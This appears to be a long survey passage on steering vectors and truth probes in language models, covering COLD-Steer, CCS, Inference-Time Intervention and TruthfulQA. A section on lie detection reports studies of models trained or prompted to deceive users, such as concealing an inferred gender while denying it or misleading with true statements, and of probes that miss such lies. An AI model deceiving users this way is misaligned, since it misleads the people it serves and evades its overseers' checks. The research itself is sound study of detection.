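*COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) uses gradients to find which parts of an activation affect the answer. A gradient measures how much an error would change if a number inside the model changed slightly. The method estimates how one step of fine-tuning on the examples would change the activations for a new prompt, then adds that change without fine-tuning the model.

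The more effective version in most of their tests, COLD-FD (for "finite difference"), works as follows:

1. For each of the N examples, compute a loss, which is lower the more the model favours the desired answer. Find the gradient of the loss for every weight in the model and add up the gradients to get g.
2. Run the new prompt through the original model and record its activation Z at the chosen layer.
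3. Shift the weights by εg, where ε is a tiny number (10⁻⁶), run the prompt again and record the new activation Z′.
4. Restore the weights and add −η(Z′ − Z)/(εN) to the activation, where η is the steering strength.

Suppose a model has a single weight of 2, and its activation is the weight times the input. One example gives g = −3, meaning that a larger weight would reduce the loss. For an input of 4, Z is 8. With ε = 0.001, the shifted weight is 1.997 and Z′ is 7.988. If η is 0.1, step 4 adds 0.1 × 0.012/0.001 = 1.2 to the activation. Fine-tuning would have raised the weight to 2.3 and the activation to 9.2, which is the same change. For an input of 1, step 4 would add only 0.3, so the steering adapts to the prompt. However, every new prompt requires two runs of the model, and the developer has to store g, which can be as large as the model itself.

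COLD-Kernel, a version that needs less compute, takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation instead of the weights. It averages this gradient over the examples and reverses its sign. The result is an ordinary fixed steering vector, which it adds to the activation for every prompt. Sharma and Trivedi show that the mean difference is a special case, in which the loss falls as the positive and negative activations move further apart.

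They tested both versions with 50 contrastive pairs on the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues used. The table gives the average share of two-choice questions on which the model preferred the desired answer.

| Model | No steering | Mean difference | COLD-FD | COLD-Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 62% | 72% | 84% | 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 53% | 61% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 49% | 53% | 93% | 49% |

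The gain in Qwen is too large to be chance. But the mean difference may have been at a disadvantage, because Sharma and Trivedi tried three strengths and layers 10, 15, 20 and 30, whereas Panickssery and colleagues had found the largest effects in Llama 2 7B Chat around layer 13. COLD-FD's advantage was also much smaller when the model wrote its own answers. In that model, a judge's average score for the target behaviour was 2.9 out of 10 without steering, 3.0 with the mean difference and 3.5 with COLD-FD.

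Sharma and Trivedi also varied the number of examples in Llama 2 7B and found that accuracy stayed largely stable on most behaviours. This is weak evidence that a few examples suffice, because accuracy can also stay stable when steering has no effect. On corrigibility, for instance, COLD-FD with 50 examples scored exactly the same as the unsteered model.

COLD-Kernel did better on a task with only ten examples per group. The task was to make Llama 2 7B Chat's answers to opinion questions match a demographic group's distribution of answers. For Black respondents, COLD-Kernel reduced the KL divergence between the two distributions from 2.43 to 0.86, while COLD-FD reduced it only to 2.14. Sharma and Trivedi could not explain why COLD-FD did so poorly there.

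### Optimising a vector on one example

Some methods go down to a single example. They adjust the vector until it changes the model's output as desired, so they don't need to estimate an average. Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, did this for vision-language models (VLMs), which answer questions about images. Their goal was to stop a model from describing objects that are not in the picture. The procedure has six steps:

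1. Have the model describe each image in a pool several times, and score every description by how few objects it invents.
2. Choose the image whose scores vary most. The model sometimes describes it well and sometimes badly, which supplies both a good and a bad description.
3. Have an image generator draw a picture from the model's own description. Subtract a weighted version of its image features from those of the original to get an "anchor". If the description invented a dog, the drawing should contain one, and the subtraction should point away from it.
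4. Start with a random vector, add it at one layer, and compute a loss that falls as the good description becomes more likely, the bad one becomes less likely and the vector moves closer to the anchor.
5. Adjust the vector repeatedly to reduce the loss, leaving the model's weights alone.
6. Add the finished vector to the image tokens of every new picture.

In LLaVA-v1.5, the share of descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 53.0% to 28.8%. The model also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present, down from 81.0% to 77.3%. Its accuracy when asked whether particular objects were in a picture rose on all three image collections tested, from 79.8% to 86.3% on one of them.

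The optimisation matters a lot. When Shi and colleagues applied an anchor computed from one random image to other images without optimising it, 51.4% of descriptions still contained an invented object. That is hardly different from 53.0%, given a spread of 3.1 points between runs.

The choice of image matters too. With ten randomly chosen images, each used to optimise its own vector, invented objects appeared in an average of 24.6% of descriptions, about the same as with the selected image. But the model mentioned only 67.4% of the objects that were present, fewer than with the selected image. Although the method fits the vector to one image, Shi and colleagues had to generate and score several descriptions for every image in the pool to choose it.

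### Examples for fitting, tuning and testing

Steering papers usually report the number of examples used to fit the direction. Inference-Time Intervention, a method for making answers more truthful, needed as few as 40 samples, and studies of refusal have used 32 to 128 prompts per class. A developer also needs examples to choose the layer and strength, and more to test the chosen vector on new inputs. Sharma and Trivedi, for instance, fitted their vectors to 50 examples but used a separate validation set to choose among 12 combinations of layer and strength.

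Tuning and testing on the same examples, as Panickssery and colleagues did, can inflate the results considerably. If 12 settings each succeed exactly half the time, and a developer tests each on a different set of 20 examples, the best will appear to succeed about 68% of the time on average, purely by chance. Testing that setting again on enough new examples would show its true rate. With 50 test questions and a success rate of 70%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, and reducing it to 4 points takes about 500 questions. Testing a vector can therefore require more labelled examples than fitting it.

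With 100 matched pairs, it makes sense to hold some back from fitting. In the worked example, fitting the direction on 50 examples per class instead of 100 lowers the cosine only from 0.91 to 0.84, and leaves 50 pairs for tuning and a rough test. At least some of the test examples should come from a different source, because a test on the same dataset would not reveal that dataset's biases. If one user's history is too short to divide this way, the developer could choose the layer and strength on other users' data and keep the history for fitting and testing.

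## Do truth probes detect truth?

Testing on sentences from a different source is especially important for truth probes, because other properties correlate with truth in almost any set of labelled sentences. For example, true sentences tend to be more familiar than false ones, so a probe that detects only familiarity could still separate them well.

"Truth probe" can also refer to a probe that detects whether a statement is true, whether the answer to a question is correct, or whether the model is lying. A lie here is a false statement that the model represents as false, so a sincere mistake is not a lie. Because these concepts differ, a probe that works for one may fail for another.

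### The first claims

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the statements from tables of facts. For example, a true statement gave hydrogen's atomic number as 1, and a false one replaced it with another element's number, such as 34. They ran each statement through a model, recorded an activation, and trained a small neural network to predict from it whether the statement was true. This network could use more complicated patterns than the weighted sum that a linear probe computes.

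"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" trained a classifier on a model's hidden activations to label statements as true or false, and tested it on topics absent from its training data. On average, the classifier labelled 71% of statements correctly using Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% using Llama 2 7B. Prompting OPT-6.7B with a few labelled statements and asking it about another gave only 54% accuracy. The labels recorded whether each statement was factually true, regardless of what the model represented, so the classifier was trained to detect true statements rather than lies, despite the paper's title.

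Labels become a problem when nobody knows the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs none, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question. CCS turns each question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and trains a linear probe to give the texts probabilities of being true, p₊ and p₋. Training minimises

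(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving every text 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average activation of all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and did the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe could not simply detect the last word.

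"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested whether CCS could pick the correct answer to two-choice questions, some of which asked about the sentiment or topic of a text. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, adding wrongly answered questions to the prompt lowered the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS scored 82.1% before and 83.8% after. The model's activations apparently still contained the right answer when its output was wrong.

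### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt both methods in LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated statements. The supervised classifiers labelled 81–83% of scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were correct only 37–41% of the time, below the 50% or so expected from guessing. This suggests that the classifiers detected something that negation doesn't change, such as the close connection between the earth, the sun and orbiting. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions only to 53–60%.

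CCS did no better. Its probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy was 50–57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because the method uses the better of the two ways to label the probe's output. At the last layer, the probe gave plain sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect "not", even though subtracting the averages should have hidden that difference. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that even when the subtraction works, it removes only the most prominent difference between the two texts, and the next most prominent may not be knowledge.

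Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that better data would not fully solve the problem. Consistency cannot single out truth, because other properties satisfy it too. For example, a probe could give a statement the probability that it is "true and commonly believed", and give its negation the remaining probability. The two always add up to one, so the probe meets CCS's consistency condition.

Labels can't show that a probe detects truth either. Researchers can label only sentences whose truth they know, and most of these are also easy to verify and widely accepted. A probe that detects whether the scientific community accepts a claim would pass tests on them. It would fail on the disputed questions for which people most want a truth probe, and researchers wouldn't notice because they have no labels for those questions.

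### Simple statements and larger models

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with cleaner data. They used fixed templates to write statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and which of two numbers is larger. They then added negations with "not", comparisons with "smaller than", and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". They limited the concept to the truth of statements, excluding correct answers to questions and dishonest expressions of opinion.

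Negated statements also help to separate truth from probability. Llama 2 70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", although this completion makes the sentence false. Truth and text probability had a correlation of 0.85 across the city statements, but −0.63 across their negations. For the Spanish translations, the figures were 0.95 and −0.89. As a further control, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called "likely" from text without factual claims that ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token.

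Probes trained on "likely" did well on the Spanish translations, where probable sentences are usually true, but worse than chance on some datasets where probable sentences are usually false. Probes trained on truth transferred much better. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, whether built with the mean difference, logistic regression or CCS. Comparing numbers has so little in common with translating Spanish words that these probes must have captured something fairly general.

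Transfer was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter model, which may be because smaller models represent truth along different directions for different kinds of statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false "larger than" statements separated along one direction and "smaller than" statements along the opposite one. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both separated along the same direction. Alignment also increased with depth. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then almost at right angles, and finally aligned in later layers.

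Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models and early layers represent simpler features, such as how closely two things are associated, and that truth emerges later. Training on statements together with their negations can cancel an association feature. Suppose an activation has one number for truth and one for association. Among plain city statements, the true ones are 1 higher on truth and 2 higher on association, so the mean difference between true and false statements is (1, 2). Among negated statements, it is (1, −2), because "Paris is not in France" has a strong association but is false. Pooling equal numbers of both kinds gives (1, 0), which leaves only the difference in truth. In the paper's experiment, adding negated city statements improved transfer, though mainly to other negated statements.

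Model size alone cannot explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed, since their model had 33 billion parameters. The simpler training sentences probably helped too. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) later reported 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies with a classifier designed to overcome the negation problem, so negation no longer looks like a fundamental obstacle. But probes may still be detecting what is commonly believed rather than what is true, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements cannot rule this out.

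### Making a model treat false statements as true

A probe may detect information that the model never uses, so Marks and Tegmark also intervened on the activations. To find out where to intervene, they used a prompt that listed statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and ended with an unlabelled one, "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They replaced the activations in this prompt, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". This had a strong effect at the city's name, at the position where the model predicts the label, and at the end of the statement, including its full stop. The model seems to collect information about the whole statement at the end of it.

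They then added each probe's direction at those positions while the model labelled Spanish translations, and measured the normalised indirect effect (NIE). Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. For false statements,

NIE = (D for steered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An NIE of 0 means steering changed nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. If D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and steering raises D for the false statements to 0.3, the NIE is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. The table gives the results for steering the model to label false statements "TRUE".

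| Training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| "Likely" | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

With city statements in the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference had an effect of 0.77, compared with 0.13 for logistic regression, although the two classified the translations with about the same accuracy. In the larger model, their effects were almost equal.

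Part of the gap probably comes from steering strength. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that it moved the average false statement to the probe score of the average true one. This makes a vector's length equal to the length of the mean difference multiplied by the cosine between the two directions. Probe directions tilt away from the mean difference to avoid noisy parts of the activation, so their vectors are always shorter. At the cosines of 0.25–0.46 that Sadeghi and Becker measured in other models, they would be a quarter to just under half as long as the mean difference.

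The direction in the "likely" row came from text that makes no factual claims. It was a poor truth probe, yet its mean difference steered nearly as well as the one from city statements. Marks and Tegmark point out that true and probable almost coincide in the Spanish translations, so making "goat" look like a probable translation of "fruta" may have been enough to get the label "TRUE". The "likely" direction was weaker at turning true statements into false ones, with effects of 0.54 and 0.27 in the two models, compared with 0.90 and 0.89 for cities. Repeating the experiment on negated translations, where the true sentences are improbable, would help to separate the effect of truth from that of probability. For now, a direction's ability to change a model's TRUE/FALSE labels is not enough to show that it represents truth.

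### How training could produce a truth direction

Language models learn to predict text, which contains many falsehoods, so it is not obvious why they would represent truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that models do so because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. If a model recognises that a text's claim of a faked moon landing is false, it can give "flat" a higher probability when the text turns to the shape of the earth.

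They looked for such clustering in news articles where annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2% of the events were marked as certainly not having happened, and two events from the same article were both in this group about twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is indirect, because an article can truthfully report that an event did not happen.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a small one-layer transformer on sequences of two pairs, such as France–Paris and Churchill–British. In a fixed share of sequences both pairs were correct, and in the rest the second member of each pair was random. If the share is 80%, a model that ignores the first pair can give the correct ending of the second pair a probability of only about 0.8. A model that checks the first pair can give that ending a probability of nearly 1 after a correct pair and spread probability over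 many endings after a wrong one.

In the trained model, "France" adds a vector for its expected partner, "Paris", and the word that actually follows subtracts its own vector. If that word is "Paris", the two vectors largely cancel and leave a short activation. If it is "Rome", both vectors remain and the activation is longer. Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, then rescales activations to a similar length. This enlarges whatever else a short activation contains, which makes the model more confident after a true pair and allows a linear probe to tell true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of this model, no linear probe applied at the end of the first pair could separate true pairs from false ones without the rescaling.

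During training, the model first memorised the pairs within a few steps and developed the linear separation much later. But "true" in this experiment only means the partner that most often completes the pair in the training data. If most texts repeated the same misconception, the model would treat it as true. The account explains how a truth direction could apply across topics and also makes Levinstein and Herrmann's worry about common belief more plausible.

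### Wrong answers that look like recalled facts

Probes for correct answers have a different weakness, which depends on why the model gets an answer wrong. A model may guess a person's birthplace because it has learned nothing about them, or it may misapply a real association. Barack Obama has strong links to Chicago, which can lead a model to the correct answer that his political career began there and to the wrong answer that he was born there.

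Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated the two kinds of error in Llama 3 8B. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed. They counted an error as associated with the subject if the output changed more than it did on average for correct answers. This gave 1,406 associated errors, 7,381 unassociated errors and 3,506 correct answers.

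A probe on the last token distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but for associated errors the AUROC was only 0.69. In Mistral 7B, the AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.63. Each probe was trained on 2,000 examples that included the kind of error it was tested on, so poor transfer cannot explain the gap. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of answers in the most popular group and 1% in the least popular.

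These results suggest that probes are poor at detecting correct answers, but they are less clear evidence that probes fail to detect what the model represents as true. If a model wrongly represents Obama as born in Chicago, a probe that tracks the model's beliefs should score that answer as true. Such a probe could detect lies, but not false statements that the model believes.

There may also be more than one signal to detect. According to *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), the signal depends mainly on information flowing from the question to the answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and on patterns within the answer when it does not. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues partly confirmed earlier findings in two open models but had difficulty extending them to statements that models had generated.

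### Testing probes on lies

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (October 2026) tested how well lie probes transfer in Llama 3.1 8B. Both texts in each training pair contained the same true fact with its last five words removed, but one system prompt described the assistant as honest and the other as deceptive. The best probes had an AUROC of 1 on new pairs of this kind.

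The best probe still reached 0.992 on a test called AI Liar, but none exceeded 0.706 on another, Roleplaying. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive versions differ only in the background given in the system prompt, and the assistant's answer is identical. In Roleplaying, the background stays the same and the answer differs. The probes may therefore have learned to detect deceptive settings rather than deceptive answers. Model size may matter too, since a similar probe from Apollo Research had reached 0.964 on Roleplaying in a 70-billion-parameter model.

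A test of lie detection also requires a model that represents the truth while stating the opposite. Fine-tuning a model to claim that the sky is green might change what it represents as true, or teach it to repeat the sentence without representing it as false. In *Did you lie?*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of existing test models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to lie about.

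Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering. One kind treats the user as female and chooses feminine word forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when the user asks. Its reasoning shows that it is withholding the information. The researchers kept only answers whose reasoning showed the hidden belief, and checked that the belief also affected tasks outside the training data.

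The table compares lies that models were prompted to tell with lies told by these specially trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly labelled honest, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
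| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still tended to score lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy fell almost to chance because the cutoff no longer separated the two. Cooney and colleagues had set that cutoff so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary answers. A new cutoff might recover some accuracy, but choosing one would require known lies from the model being tested.

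Training was not the only cause of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to keep the same secret about the user's gender, Apollo's probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were already near chance. The "did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this model, so fine-tuning probably reduced its performance. GPT-5.5 Pro reached 0.82 on the trained lies by reading the models' reasoning, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were visible there.

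A more flexible detector did not solve the transfer problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study for Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether they had lied in a conversation. Fine-tuning can change how the model processes the conversation, whereas a linear probe only reads the resulting activations. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. Detectors trained on one form of pretended inability transferred to another, but those trained on factual lies did not transfer to roleplay.

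Some of this failure may come from the labels. About a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed the conversations, and a model playing a company spokesperson may not represent its statements as lies. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 when asked whether the conversation contained a lie, though the data came from the same controlled settings.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss deception that relies on statements that are misleading but not false, because it would score them as true. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive this way.

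## Does steering toward truth make answers more accurate?

A direction that detects truth imperfectly could still be worth adding to a model's activations if the model then gave fewer false answers. The best-known attempt, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI, 2023), doubled one model's score on a benchmark of common misconceptions. Much of the later work on truthful steering uses ITI's method, the same benchmark or both. But a model can score higher on that benchmark without getting more facts right.

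### Inference-Time Intervention

ITI steers attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. LLaMA-7B, the main model in the original experiments, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Every head computes a short activation of its own before adding its output to the stream. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on questions followed by true or false answers, and record each head's activation at the last token.
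2. Train a separate linear probe for every head on part of the data, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
3. Rank the heads by that accuracy and keep the top K. Many of the others do little better than chance, so steering them would mostly add noise.
4. For each chosen head, compute the mean difference between true and false answers and scale it to length 1. Call this direction θ, and let σ be the standard deviation of the head's activations along it.
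5. While the model writes, shift the activation a of each chosen head at every generated token:

a' = a + ασθ

The steering strength α is therefore measured in standard deviations. At α = 5, steering shifts a head with a σ of 0.2 by 1 and a head with a σ of 0.6 by 3.

ITI uses the probes only to choose which heads to steer, and takes the steering directions from the mean differences. In the ITI experiments, LLaMA-7B scored 42.3% when steered along the mean differences, 34.8% when steered along the probe weights, and 30.5% without steering. This fits the later finding that steering works better along directions closer to the mean difference.

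In the main experiment, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. But few-shot prompting, which puts some example questions and answers before the new question, raised LLaMA-7B's score to 49.5% without access to its activations.

### What the TruthfulQA score rewards

All these scores come from TruthfulQA, the benchmark that Sadeghi and Becker also used. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance. One question is "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues would expect larger models to be less truthful if models learn false answers by imitating human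 text.

The benchmark is therefore a favourable test for steering. A model that repeats a popular myth about watermelon seeds was probably also trained on the correction, so its activations may already contain the right answer.

An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is true. Because a model could get a truth score of 100% by declining every question, judges also rate whether each answer is informative. The main score is usually the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

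This product can rise even if the model gives no new correct answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 correctly and 50 falsely. The product is 50% true × 100% informative = 50%. If steering turns 25 of the false answers into "I have no comment", 75% of the answers are true and 75% are informative, so the product rises to 56%. If steering does the same to the other 25, all the answers are true but only 50% are informative, so the product falls back to 50%. In general, replacing a false answer with "I have no comment" raises the product only while the informative share is larger than the true share. *A mini-project for the Neel Nanda MATS track*, a small study that adapts ITI to encourage such replies, warns about the same problem.

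ITI's score rises and then falls as the steering strength α grows. Moderate steering makes more answers true, but strong steering makes the model reply "I have no comment" even to questions it could have answered correctly. Truthfulness then stays high while informativeness drops, which lowers the score because it is the product of the two. The developers chose α near the peak, so the best setting depends on how heavily the score penalises non-answers as well as on how well the direction works.

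True and false answers in the benchmark also differ in style. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), Alex Turner showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. In that version, several false options often paraphrase each other, so the correct one stands out. The benchmark's creators responded with a two-option version, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, and matched the false option to the true one in format and length where they could.

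*Judging by the Cover* reports that even in this version, logistic regression can distinguish true answers from false ones without the question, using six features of the text, including whether the answer opens with a negation, how much it hedges and its word count. A steering vector computed from TruthfulQA answers may therefore partly push a model toward the style of true answers, for instance by making it deny or hedge more often.

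Testing on other benchmarks helps to show whether steering makes answers more truthful or only changes their style. In the original ITI experiments, the TruthfulQA directions also produced small gains on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU, which test general knowledge. In later experiments with newer models, described below, ITI lowered accuracy on MMLU.

### Choosing among several directions

If true answers take several forms, such as confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, a single steering vector may push every answer toward the same form. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by giving each attention head a small set of directions and choosing among them for each input.

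The method first sorts a head's activations for true answers into two to six clusters, and does the same for false answers. It then pairs each false cluster with a true one and uses the vector from the false cluster to the true one as a steering direction. Among all possible pairings, it keeps the one whose directions are most alike. Suppose the false clusters are centred at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the true clusters at (1, 2) and (10, 3). Pairing neighbours gives the directions (1, 2) and (0, 3), which have a cosine of 0.89. The opposite pairing gives (10, 3) and (−9, 2), which have a cosine of −0.87. The method keeps the first pairing because its directions are more alike. The vectors in the second mostly describe the distance between clusters, which has nothing to do with truth.

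While the model writes, one version of IDEEA uses the nearest cluster's direction. Another, called min-perp, picks the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the current activation, to preserve as much as possible of what the activation already represents.

The table gives the share of answers that were both true and informative, which a model can't raise by declining to answer. Wang and colleagues describe their score as a product of two rates, but their figures match this share. "Mean difference" is a single vector at one layer of the residual stream. Spectral editing replaces the activation with a projection that keeps what it shares with true answers and removes what it shares with false ones.

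| Model | No steering | ITI | Mean difference | Spectral editing | IDEEA (min-perp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.7% | 50.9% | 75.7% | 87.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.6% | 75.2% | 74.7% | 83.5% | 79.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7% | 81.0% | 77.0% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9% | 68.1% | 70.4% | 72.7% | 81.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.5% | 77.0% | 69.4% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.9% | 46.3% | 29.4% | 27.1% | 57.2% |

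Wang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 34% for min-perp, which chooses a direction for each input, and 17% for spectral editing, the strongest method that treats all inputs alike. But half of min-perp's average comes from the smallest model, whose score doubled. In the other five models, the average gain was 20% for min-perp and 21% for spectral editing. Min-perp is therefore more consistent than the alternatives, but it does not clearly beat the best of them in larger models.

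Most of the improvement came from the models answering more often. Averaged over the six models, min-perp raised the share of informative answers from 73% to 85%, while the share of false answers fell only from 13% to 10%. The models were already truthful most of the time, partly because every question came with six examples, so they had less room to improve on truthfulness than on informativeness.

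Wang and colleagues argue that fixed directions tend to push models into refusing, because a refusal is always "true" and chat models produce refusals easily. Their figures only partly support this. In Llama 2 7B, ITI raised the share of uninformative answers from 37% to 45%, but outright refusals fell from 37% to 31%, so the increase came from other kinds of uninformative answer. Steering with the single mean difference cut refusals to 15%. Across the six models, ITI made answers less informative in three and more informative in the other three. A fixed direction can therefore make a model evasive, as the inverted U shows, but does not always do so.

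### Turning wrong answers into "I don't know"

If a model lacks the information to answer a question, such as when an obscure politician was born, "I don't know" is better than a made-up date. A steering vector that produced this response only in such cases would be useful even though it added no knowledge.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this on 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions about people, places and works of widely varying fame. Each model answered every question once with its most likely words and five more times with random sampling, and could always answer "I don't know". When none of the six answers was correct, they called the error uncertain if the first answer recurred in at most two of the five samples, and confident if it recurred in at least four.

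They then computed a mean difference between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one, and steered toward "unknown". The models declined most of the questions they could not answer, so this direction mainly separates questions the model declines from questions it answers correctly. The table gives the change in the share of "I don't know" answers, in percentage points.

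| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |

Steering helped Gemma more than it hurt, removing about 70 of the uncertain and confident errors and only 5 correct answers out of 644. But nearly all of Gemma's 576 confident errors remained, and repeated sampling would not reveal these either. In Llama, steering helped more with uncertain errors but also suppressed more correct answers than in the other models.

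Sadeghi and Becker reduced the loss of correct answers by steering only the questions that a probe flagged as unanswerable. In Llama, the loss fell from 7 points to 2, while 65% of the gain on uncertain errors remained. With the loss held at 2 points, using the probe kept 29 points of the gain, while turning down the steering strength kept 25. In Qwen, the probe kept 25 points and weaker steering kept 12. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) extends this idea by adjusting the steering while the model writes, using signs of the model's uncertainty instead of a fixed truth direction.

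For 139 of the three models' wrong answers on PopQA, the same model gave the correct answer in at least one of its five samples. Steering toward "unknown" corrected about 10 of these errors, and steering in a random direction corrected about 9. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that both merely switched the model between answers that were almost tied. A vector meant to produce "I don't know" would not be expected to help a model retrieve facts, so this result is weak evidence about vectors meant to produce the truth.

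### Detecting errors without correcting them

Two studies from 2026 tried to correct wrong answers directly. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues tested seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, on 500 trivia questions. They trained probes to predict whether an answer would be wrong. To steer the models, they computed the difference between the averages for right and wrong answers in a compressed version of the activations, and added it at the best layer. Steering corrected none of the roughly 2,400 wrong answers at any of the six strengths tested, three in each direction.

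Roy and colleagues' finding of exactly zero corrections is hard to interpret. Even random pushes corrected a few near-ties in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, so zero suggests that the push was too weak or in the wrong place. Roy and colleagues changed the activation only once, at the last token before the answer, whereas ITI acts on dozens of heads at every generated token. They acknowledge that their settings may explain the result. Six of the seven models also had not been trained to follow instructions, and the smallest answered only 10–13% of the questions correctly, so in many cases there was probably no right answer for steering to bring out.

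Their probes weren't very good at detecting errors either. The highest AUROC in any model was 0.73, and in the five largest models, the probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted errors better. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.75 for the answer's probability. The probe's remaining advantage is that it works before the model writes anything, so a system could look up the question or refuse it without waiting for an answer.

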